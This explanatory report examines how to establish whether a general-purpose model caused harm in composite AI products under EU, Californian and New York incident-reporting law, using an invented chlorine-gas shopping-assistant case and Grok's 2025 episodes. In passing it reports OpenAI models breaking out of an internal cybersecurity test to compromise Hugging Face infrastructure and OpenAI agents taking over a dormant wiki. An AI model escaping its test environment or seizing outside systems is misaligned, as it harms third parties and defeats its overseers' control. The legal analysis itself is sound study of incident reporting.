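# Establishing a general-purpose model's causal contribution to harm in composite AI products

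## Composite AI products and the duty to trace harm to a model

A general-purpose AI model is a trained program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, translating, coding and answering questions, and that companies can build into many different products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People almost always use such a model through a composite product, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or the help window of an online shop, which combines the model with instructions, documents, other software and sometimes other models, often from several companies. When a composite product contributes to serious harm, the model's maker and the regulator have to judge whether the model caused all or part of that harm. This judgement has legal consequences in the European Union, where the makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents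 to the authorities.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. *Recital 97*, in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, gives legal certainty as the reason for the distinction. A shop's AI assistant is therefore an AI system, and the model inside it is one component.

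### What surrounds the model

The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Training fixes the weights before the product goes into use. On each call, the model works only from its weights and the text, images or sound in its input, so nearly everything it uses about a particular shop or customer has to come from another part of the product.

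One such part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's conversation begins, which might set a tone, forbid certain subjects or limit the length of answers. A few sentences here can change a product's behaviour a great deal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok caused it, in May 2025, to begin bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The paper compares this with an episode from the month before, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. The suspected cause there was training, and OpenAI could only conjecture that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together produced the problem. To a user, the two episodes would have looked much the same, because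 in both a chatbot started behaving oddly after an update.

In retrieval, the product fetches documents, such as product sheets or company policies, and adds them to the model's input. The model can use them in its answer, but it can also repeat their errors. Tools let the model act as well as write, for example by searching the web, querying a database or placing an order. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. On busy days the database rejects some requests and the agent falls back on generic advice, which is worse even though the model hasn't changed.

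The scaffold is the code that connects these components. It assembles the model's input from the system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved documents, runs the tools the model calls, and passes on the output. A scaffold can fail silently. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent cannot fix a bug because the scaffold passes it only some of the error messages.

Many products add a guard model, usually a smaller one, which checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Guard models miss some dangerous content. Some products also contain a router, which is software that sends each request to one of several models, for instance a cheap one for easy questions and an expensive one for hard ones. Two customers who type the same question into the same product may therefore get answers from different models without knowing it.

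Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into system factors (training, system prompt, scaffold), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information supplied) and the agent's own "cognitive errors", such as misreading a request. In their account, a chain of causes leading to an incident can include all three. The scheme is useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for deciding what came from the model, because it groups training with the scaffold, and different companies are often responsible for these in a composite product.

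### Who controls the parts, and who can see them

Three roles matter. The model provider develops the general-purpose model and places it on the market. The downstream provider builds the model into a product. The deployer uses that product in its work or offers it to its customers. One company can hold more than one role. Under the Act's definition, a downstream provider may integrate its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Where the companies are separate, the usual division is roughly as follows:

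| Part | Who usually controls it | Who can usually observe it in a given case |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training | Model provider | Model provider |
| System prompt | Downstream provider, sometimes with additions from the deployer | Downstream provider; also the model provider, if the model runs on its servers |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer or its suppliers write them; downstream provider builds the search | Deployer and downstream provider; the model provider at most sees the passages that reach the model |
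| Tools | Downstream provider connects them; the deployer or outside firms often run them | Whoever runs the tool sees its effects; the model provider at most sees the request and the reply |
| Scaffold | Downstream provider | Downstream provider |
| Guard model | Its maker trains it; downstream provider chooses it and sets how strict it is | Downstream provider, and the maker if it hosts the guard model |
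| Router | Downstream provider, or the model provider if it offers several models under one name | Whoever operates the router |

How much the model provider can see depends on how the downstream provider runs the model. If the downstream provider sends each request to the model provider's servers, those servers receive the whole input, though contracts and privacy settings may prevent the model provider from keeping or reading it. If the downstream provider downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines, the model provider sees nothing.

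The EU's Code of Practice allows for the fact that this view is partial. The Code, which dates from July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's edition of the relevant part of the Code, a provider must keep a detailed description of how its model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". The signatories also recognise that information about an incident is often dispersed and may be gone by the time they hear of it, which makes the records each company holds important.

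### A duty on the model, a definition for the system

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, as worded in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. They must report without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises model providers, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty covers only the most capable models, and a model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

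What, then, is a serious incident? On the European Commission's page, Article 3(49) defines it as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
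- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition of a serious incident does not mention models. The duty to report falls on the maker of a component, but a failure of the whole product triggers it, and Article 55 has no rule linking the two. Read literally, the article might oblige a model provider to report every serious incident with any AI system in Europe, including systems that contain none of its models, which nobody can have intended. A provider trying to avoid the duty might argue instead that a model is not a system and so can never have a serious incident, which would leave providers with nothing to report.

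The sensible reading lies between these, and two texts support it. In ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, the provider's duty arises where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital explains a law's purpose and guides its interpretation but creates no obligation by itself. The Code, in the Future of Life Institute edition, sets reporting deadlines for cases where the "involvement of their model" led directly or indirectly to the harm, or where the provider suspects such a link with reasonable likelihood. The definition requires the system's failure to lead to the harm, and both texts add that the model must have contributed to that failure. How strong this second link must be is a separate question, and "causes" does not obviously set the same test as "directly or indirectly led to".

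The EU did not close the gap when it amended the Act in July 2026. The consolidated text of 27 July, in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, keeps the old definition. There is also little official guidance. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) concerns Article 73, a parallel duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, and expressly excludes the duty on model providers. The law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that companies subject to both regimes may still use it as a reference point. The Commission has also published a reporting form for the model duty. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates it to 4 November 2025 and notes that its fields follow the Code. The form lists what a provider should fill in once it has decided to report, but is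 little help in making that decision.

The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, as Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

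Reporting practice so far has been uneven. OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, though Hennis finds it hard to fit the event under any of the harms in Article 3(49). The Commission confirmed the filing but did not name the article it came under. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another episode, the "RubyGems" incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). In a third event, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, judge that this event was reportable but that future ones may not be.

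In the Hugging Face case, it was clear whose model was responsible because OpenAI was running its own models in its own test. This is harder to establish for an ordinary commercial product.

### The cleaning-products case

In an invented example, an online retailer of household goods has a shopping assistant on its website. A customer asks how to get rid of mould and limescale in a shower in one go. The assistant recommends two products from the shop, a bleach spray and an acidic limescale remover, and tells the customer to mix them. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and the customer spends four days in hospital with injured lungs.

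Four companies contributed to the answer. The retailer is the deployer. A software supplier, the downstream provider, built the assistant and sells it to many shops. It accesses the main model, a systemic-risk model, over the internet on the model provider's servers. A fourth firm supplies a smaller guard model. The main model wrote the answer. Its input included a product sheet, retrieved from the retailer's catalogue, that wrongly described the limescale remover as safe to combine with bleach. The software supplier's system prompt required answers of no more than two sentences. The guard model checked the answer and passed it.

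This is a serious incident on almost any reading, because an AI system's answer led to serious harm to a person's health. Yet Article 73 probably does not require the retailer or the software supplier to report it, since that duty covers only high-risk systems and a shopping assistant is unlikely to be one. If so, the only reporting duty under the AI Act falls on the model provider, which is the company furthest from the customer and the faulty sheet and may first learn of the case from a newspaper.

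Each company can truthfully point to another. The model provider can say that the sheet was wrong and that the answer followed it. The retailer can reply that it did not write the answer, and that warnings against mixing bleach with acid are common in the kind of text used to train models. The software supplier can point to the guard model, which it bought to catch dangerous answers. The guard model's maker can reply that its product only checks what others have written, and that the two-sentence limit left little room for a warning. An event can have several causes, so showing that the sheet contributed does not rule out the model. None of these statements settles who was at fault. Finding a cause establishes how the harm came about. Blame also requires that someone fell short of what they ought to have done. Liability is a legal decision about who must pay, and under some rules a company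 can be liable without having done anything wrong. The model could be a cause of the customer's injury even if its provider had taken every reasonable care.

EU law keeps these questions apart on paper. Signatories of the Code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Other laws govern compensation, and they remain unsettled. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind a product. In practice the separation is hard to maintain because, as Hennis observes, filing a report looks like conceding something, and a provider facing an ambiguous event has an incentive to argue that the harm was not serious enough to report. If the product is composite, the provider can also argue that another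 company's component caused the harm.

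## Deciding which causal link has to be shown

Before a model provider blames another company's component, it needs to know whether that would affect its duty to report. A faulty product sheet might remove the duty if the model has to be the main cause of the harm, but not if the model only has to be one cause among several. The relevant texts differ on two points that readers easily confuse. The first is the link required between model and harm, which may be that the model caused the harm, contributed to it materially, or merely led to it through a longer chain of events. The second is how sure the provider has to be that the link exists.

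### The wording that applies to model providers

Article 55 does not specify how a serious incident must be linked to the model. Only Recital 115 does, and ai-act-law.eu's text requires that the model's "development or use" "causes" the incident. This is the strictest verb in the EU texts, and it is not qualified by "indirectly". But the recital applies it only to part of the chain, because the Act's definition of a serious incident already covers the step from the product's failure to the harm. Together, the recital and the definition require the model to cause the product's failure, which can then lead to the harm by any route.

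The words "development or use", however, support a broader reading, because they don't require the model to have malfunctioned. The use can also be by someone other than the provider. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code of Practice defines use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors". That definition applies only to the Code, but it fits the recital too, since nearly everyone who uses these models does so through a product.

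Measure 9.3 of the Code is worded more loosely. A signatory must report if "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" one of the listed harms. This describes a single link from the model to the harm, and "directly or indirectly" qualifies the whole link. "Involvement" is also weaker than "use", because a model can be involved in an event without having done anything wrong or unusual.

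The same measure has a second ground for reporting, which applies where signatories "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood such a causal relationship". This ground depends on what the provider has found out and how it interprets those findings. The first ground depends on whether the model's involvement actually led to the harm, so a provider that suspected nothing because it never looked may still have owed a report, although the deadline runs only from the day it learns that its model was involved.

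Neither the Act nor the Code gives a numerical threshold for "reasonable likelihood". The phrase also appears in the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report once they have established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, they must report as soon as they suspect a causal link. The Code keeps the "reasonable likelihood" standard even for deaths, so on a literal reading a model provider may wait for slightly firmer grounds after a death than a high-risk system provider may. This difference looks more like a drafting accident than a policy.

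For a company that has signed the Code, Measure 9.3 is the working standard. A company that has not signed has only Article 55 and the recital to go by, and it could argue that the recital's word "causes" requires a stronger causal link than Measure 9.3 does. That argument might succeed, but a recital cannot create a condition that the article lacks.

### The but-for test in the draft guidance

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, gives the most detailed official explanation of the shared phrase "directly or indirectly". The draft adopts a but-for test, under which an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if there would have been no "harm in its concrete form" without it.

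"In its concrete form" means the harm as it actually happened, to this person and with this severity. Even if the customer in the cleaning-products case was careless with chemicals and might well have hurt herself some other day, that is no defence, because the harm to be explained is this lung injury and these four days in hospital. The same reasoning applies when the AI system only made the harm worse. If she would have mixed the products anyway, but in smaller amounts, and had only a cough, the advice is still a cause of her injury.

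The test removes the incident or malfunction and leaves the AI system in place. The European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and a malfunction as a function "not performing as intended", with misclassifications and unexpected behaviour among its examples. For models, the draft's wording supports comparing what happened with what would have happened if the same model had given a sound answer. This comparison separates cases in which the output mattered from cases in which the model was merely present. If investigators instead imagined the product with no model, the model would count as a cause of everything the product does, because without it there would be no answer and so no injury.

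The draft also has a probabilistic variant, under which it is enough if the harm was "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred" without the malfunction. This rather garbled wording contains two thresholds, and the draft does not choose between them. "More probable" means above 50%, while "reasonably likely" could be lower.

For example, suppose investigators think there is a 70% chance that the customer would not have mixed the products without the assistant's advice, and a 30% chance that she would have mixed them anyway to treat mould and limescale together. The advice then meets both the "more probable" and the "reasonably likely" thresholds. If the 70% were 40%, the advice would fail the first threshold and might or might not meet the second.

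Now suppose that the supplier used a router and that, judging from its records, the provider's model and a cheaper one are equally likely to have written the answer. With the original 70%, the chance that the provider's model made the difference is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. The EU texts don't settle whether 35% counts as a reasonable likelihood. It probably should, because the duty exists to give early warning and a person is in hospital. The Code also lists suspicion as an alternative to an established link, so suspicion must cover cases well short of proof.

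### Indirect harm and the exclusion for wrong use

The European Commission explains indirect causation as "secondary effects" and gives four examples:

- A system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and a physician relies on the analysis in making a diagnosis or choosing a treatment that harms the patient.
- A credit-scoring system wrongly flags a person as unreliable, and a lender refuses the loan.
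- A system classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.
- A recruitment system discards well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the applications that remain.

In all four examples, a person or organisation acts on the output before anyone suffers harm, and that step does not break the causal link. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) takes the examples as a sign that the Commission envisions a broad scope. Still, each causal chain is short, with one wrong output and one decision that relies on it, and none involves a second supplier, a retrieved document or several models in sequence.

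The draft then proposes limiting direct and indirect causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and in which the incident is not due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". The customer in the cleaning-products case made no such error. She asked a shopping assistant about cleaning and followed its advice. The retailer is a harder case because its catalogue contained the false product sheet. If "system-users" includes businesses that use the system, the sheet could count as a user's error. But the error would also have to be unexpected, and anyone who builds assistants for online shops should expect mistakes in product data.

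DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports broad industry criticism of the vague terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The draft clarifies some of them for high-risk systems but does not cover model providers. The European Commission instead refers those providers to Commitment 9 of the Code, which contains Measure 9.3, and to its guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose models. According to the draft, those guidelines explain how the Commission applies the term "serious incident" to such providers. The but-for test therefore applies to models only by analogy. The analogy is fair because the Code takes the phrase "directly or indirectly" from the definition that the draft interprets, but a provider that uses it is relying on an unfinished text written for high-risk systems.

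### The guidance and the dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, and expected further changes to its scope because the draft had many placeholders. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The consultation page, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), has only the draft.

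The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the part of the AI Act that classifies systems as high-risk and sets requirements for them. That part now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems tied to regulated products, such as toys and lifts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the Omnibus did not change the reporting conditions in Article 73 or the definition of a serious incident.

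Article 73 is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk is in the postponed part. Article 73 will therefore probably bind few or no companies before December 2027.

The duty on model providers is in another chapter and has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because this duty applies earlier than the parallel regime in Article 73, there will be little or no practice under that article to show model providers how authorities treat indirect causes. The first hard decisions about the phrase may well concern models.

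The Omnibus also changed reporting for providers that make both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it. Their reports about the system now go to the AI Office in most cases, instead of to national authorities. Once the high-risk rules apply, such a provider may have to report the same event to the AI Office under the two regimes' differently worded standards.

### "Materially contribute" in California and New York

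California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets a different test. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model "will materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this exclusion with two others, for publicly accessible information and for lawful activity of the federal government.

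The software exclusion is the only standard compared here that explicitly addresses composite products. Its drafters saw that a model would often be one component in a larger product and decided that the model's presence alone should not be enough, but they did not define "materially".

California's wording is stricter than the but-for test about small contributions and more lenient about overlapping ones. A minor factor can pass the but-for test and still be immaterial. For example, the model's cheerful tone may have made the customer slightly more willing to trust the advice, and she would have hesitated without it. A factor can also contribute materially without being necessary, as when two components each supply the same dangerous instruction and either would have been enough.

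Material contribution also matters for only one of the four kinds of "critical safety incidents" that SB 53 requires developers to report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the first is unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights that "results in death or bodily injury". The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and this is the kind to which "materially contribute" applies. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and the fourth is deception by the model against its own developer.

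New York's RAISE Act originally used different language. It was still a bill when the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared it with the California law, and it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That would have made foreseeability central and excused developers when harm came about in an unlikely way. The Act as amended no longer differs on this point. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) now define a critical safety incident identically.

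Arnold and Llerena applied that definition to the Hugging Face breach and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Three of the four categories require actual harm at a level the breach did not reach. The fourth requires the model to use deceptive techniques against its developer, outside an evaluation designed to elicit them, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". They think the breach may meet one or more of these elements, the last being the hardest to meet, but find it far less clear that it meets all of them. Bastians and Herbosch judged the same event reportable under the AI Act, and OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. Measure 9.3 lists a "serious cybersecurity breach" separately, with no minimum number of victims. In this case, the EU and the states differ more because of the harms they list than because of their causal wording.

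### The OECD's definition

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many governments borrow, has no reporting duty of its own. The European Commission quotes its definition in the draft guidance and seeks to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems". The incident is serious if the harm is a death, serious harm to health or another grave result on a list similar to the AI Act's.

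The OECD's definition is wider in two ways. It includes incidents that arise from ordinary use, so a system can have an incident while working exactly as designed. It also includes incidents that "one or more" systems produce together, which suits products where one AI system hands work to another. Like the AI Act's definition, though, it concerns systems, so it doesn't help decide whether the model inside a system was a cause.

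### The cleaning-products case under each standard

As described earlier, the main model wrote the answer telling the customer to mix the two products, and its input contained the retailer's false sheet.

| Standard | Link required | Certainty required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 115 | The model's development or use "causes" the incident | Not stated | Probably met, though the provider can argue that the sheet was the cause |
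| Code, Measure 9.3 | The model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to the harm | Link exists, or provider suspects it "with reasonable likelihood" | Met |
| Draft guidance on Article 73, by analogy | No such harm without the malfunction | Certain, "reasonably likely" or "more probable" | Met for the assistant; for the model, it depends on what counts as a malfunction |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Material contribution to a catastrophic harm | Not stated | Not met, because one person was injured |
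| OECD definition | Development, use or malfunction of AI systems "directly or indirectly" leads to harm | Not stated | Met for the assistant; the definition does not assess the model |

In Europe the harm is clearly severe enough, because the draft guidance counts a condition that requires hospital treatment as serious harm to health. In California the case fails on severity, before causation is considered. Sixty injured customers would probably not change that, because the Californian definition requires the deaths or injuries to come from a single incident. Goodwin also describes the definition as concerning events such as help with chemical weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control, and bad cleaning advice to sixty households is not one of these.

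The row for the draft guidance does not show that there is a dispute over whether the model malfunctioned. The assistant did, since nobody intends a shop's assistant to recommend making chlorine gas. But the provider can argue that the model did not, because a model in a product with retrieval is supposed to rely on the documents it receives, and this one did. A critic can reply that such a model is also supposed to detect when a document contradicts well-known safety advice. The answer depends on what the provider claimed about its model and on how the model behaves with and without the sheet.

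A small change to the facts separates the standards further. Suppose the model had written three sentences, recommending the bleach spray for the mould, then the limescale remover for the tiles, and then warning the customer never to use them on the same day. The scaffold cut the answer after two sentences, and the customer used both products at once. Read literally, Measure 9.3 may still be met, because the model's involvement produced the text she followed. Under the but-for test, the malfunction was the scaffold's, and the injury would not have happened without it. Under California's wording, leaving aside the number of victims, this is close to a clear case for the software exclusion. It would also be odd to say, in the recital's terms, that the use of the model caused the incident. A standard that requires the provider to report this incident does so because the model was present, which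 is true of every incident in every product built on it.

### How far "indirectly" reaches

No EU text states an outer limit for "indirectly" as it applies to models.

The wording favours a broad reading. The word appears in both the Act and the Code without a qualifier such as "materially" or "probably", and California's statute shows that legislators can add one when they want it. Under the draft guidance, a doctor's or an employer's own decision does not rule out a causal link. Under the Code, signatories are to take account of the other software around a model because of its "importance to the model's effects", which treats what happens through that software as an effect of the model.

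The purpose of reporting supports the same conclusion. The European Commission lists an early-warning system first among the aims of Article 73, and early warning requires reports before the cause is established. Arnold and Llerena similarly object that the American laws demand the information needed to judge an incident before a report is due, when reports should produce that information. The Code's rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing also makes it less risky to report a case that turns out to have another cause.

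The first argument for a narrow reading is the number of reports that a broad one would require. If "indirectly" covers everything that would not have happened without the model, the provider of a popular model would have to report nearly every serious incident in thousands of products, even when its model worked perfectly. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission reads the category of fundamental-rights breaches narrowly to spare authorities a flow of reports that need no action. The same reasoning applies to causation, because the AI Office would learn little from reports filed whenever a model was present.

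A second argument for a narrow reading relies on the Code's purpose, but it is hard to reconcile with the text. Signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of systemic risk, which the Code ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A much weaker model could have written the cleaning advice, so on this view the case falls outside the AI Office's remit. However, Measure 9.3 lists a single death and serious harm to one person's health without requiring any link to advanced capabilities, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own terms. The argument is stronger on how much detail a report needs, which the Code ties to the severity of the incident.

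Defenders of a narrow reading can also argue that it would lose little information, because providers already need to track more than they report. As Hennis points out, three measures of the Code require signatories to take account of near misses as well as serious incidents. But the Code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened and did not, so a customer's actual lung injury would not count as one, however remote the model's part in it.

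The exclusion in the draft guidance also gives model providers little protection. It depends on a system's intended purpose, a term the Act defines only for AI systems, and a model sold for every kind of task has no narrow purpose that a use could fall outside. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is also broad, since in Osborne Clarke's text it includes misuse that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". If companies routinely connect a model to document searches, its provider can hardly claim that a bad document was unforeseeable.

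The Code's rules on what a report contains offer a better limit. A signatory has to describe "the model's outputs that (directly or indirectly) led to the serious incident". That suggests the causal chain must run through something the model produced, such as a sentence, a missing warning or a request to a tool. It seems reasonable to require also that this output made harm of that kind more likely. In the original cleaning-products case, the instruction to mix the products meets both conditions, despite the false sheet. In the version with the shortened answer, the model's output contained the warning, so the link fails even though the model was involved. If the same model had written an advertisement that introduced the customer to the limescale remover, the advertisement might pass a but-for test, but it would hardly have made a chlorine accident more likely.

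No authority has adopted this limit, and it needs at least one exception. Measure 9.3 also covers the theft of model weights, where the harm may begin before the model has produced anything. The limit concerns only which kind of link has to be shown. A provider that does not yet know whether the scaffold cut a warning out of the answer cannot use the limit to avoid reporting, because the Code requires a report as soon as the provider suspects a link with reasonable likelihood.

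## Settling what counts as the model and which model was involved

An investigator has to decide what counts as the model before checking whether a harm came about through the model's output. Model providers often run other components alongside the weights. These may include a filter that blocks dangerous answers, a default system prompt and tools such as web search, and each could count as part of the model or part of the product around it. The investigator also has to establish which model was involved, because the product may have used a different model or version from the one its maker believes it used.

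### Three possible boundaries

A weights-only boundary covers only the model's trained parameters. A packaged-model boundary adds the filters and default system prompt that the provider supplies with them. A hosted-service boundary also includes the tools that the provider runs.

Suppose that in the cleaning-products case the model provider has its own filter, which normally blocks any answer that recommends mixing bleach with acid, but a configuration error switched it off for an hour. The weights generated the dangerous sentence, so the model is one cause of the injury under all three boundaries. But the component that failed was the filter, which counts as part of the model under every boundary except the weights-only one. Now suppose that the filter worked as usual, but the software supplier was using the model provider's hosted document search, which dropped a safety warning from the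 product sheet. That is a failure of the model only under the hosted-service boundary.

The Code of Practice comes closest to choosing between these. Its glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, allows for many versions of the same model, including those fine-tuned for different purposes, those "with access to different tools" and those with different safety or security mitigations. "Model" then means whichever version the context requires. A model with its filter switched off is therefore still a version of that model. The wording on tools concerns only access, so a version that can search the web differs from one that can't, but the search engine does not become part of the model.

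The Code is ambiguous about whether a system prompt is part of the model. Its glossary defines a system prompt as something "provided to a model", which suggests an outside input, but an appendix on evaluations lists it among "model specifications". The distinction matters less once a provider has decided to report, because the Code's root cause analysis must cover the inputs used and any failure of the safeguards against systemic risk.

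The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also define a model broadly. A model begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general capabilities, and includes any later development by the provider, before or after release. A provider therefore can't avoid responsibility for an incident by arguing that a recent update created a new model. However, the guidelines are not binding, and their examples of development techniques all concern weights, so they are less helpful for deciding whether filters and prompts are part of the model.

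The packaged-model boundary fits these texts best for the reporting duty. It does give a provider that adds a filter more ways to fail than one that releases bare weights. But a weights-only boundary has a worse drawback, because a provider could rely on its filter to show that the model is safe and then disown the filter when it fails. Whichever boundary a provider uses, it should name the component that failed, so that people know whether to retrain the model or switch a filter back on.

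### The Grok episodes of May and July 2025

xAI twice put the blame for its chatbot's behaviour on something other than the language model. After Grok began raising "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, the company said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok response bot on the social network X on 14 May. According to the statement, which IT-Online quotes, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made it had got around xAI's review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

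On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot added outdated instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and identified three groups of lines as responsible. These lines told Grok to reply like a human, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok".

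That claim is plausible if it means that the weights had not changed, but much weaker if it means that the model made no difference. xAI says it used ablations to look for the responsible wording in the instructions. An experiment that varies the instructions but not the model can only find causes in the instructions. To rule out the model, xAI would have had to give the same instructions to other models or earlier versions, and its statement mentions no such test.

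The lines xAI identified do not mention Hitler, and a model that was better at refusing might have followed them without praising him. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", a tendency that training probably helped create. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also judged that Grok's training and the material it draws on had likely played a role. That is an outsider's inference, but it fits the facts better than "independent" does. The model seems to have contributed less in May, when the prompt itself called for the political response.

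| Boundary | May: altered system prompt | July: outdated instructions added by upstream code |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | The fault is outside the model, which followed an instruction | The fault is outside the model, but the model supplied the extremist content |
| Packaged model | The fault is inside if the bot's prompt counts as the model's default prompt | The instructions are inside on the same condition; the code that added them is outside |
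| Hosted service | As for the packaged model | As for the packaged model, plus any xAI tool that fetched posts for the bot to read |

The condition about the default prompt is hard to settle because xAI both developed the model and ran the product. On its GitHub page, xAI lists prompts for two products, its chat assistant and the bot on X. Ezell and colleagues note that developers who use a model through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software call it, may get no default prompt. If "default" means the prompt every customer gets with the model, the bot's prompt belonged to the product and both faults lay outside the packaged model. This seems the better reading, since otherwise each of xAI's products would contain a different "model". But it does not rule out the model as a cause of the July posts, because the weights still produced their content, whatever the prompt.

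### When another company modifies the model

A downstream provider may fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of examples. The software supplier in the cleaning-products case might do this with a few thousand short, cheerful sales conversations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

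If training the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10^25. A modifier that does not know and cannot estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model. The supplier's fine-tuning might take 10^21 operations, or 1/30,000 of the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third rule and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

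A company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the threshold becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must report that model's serious incidents. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

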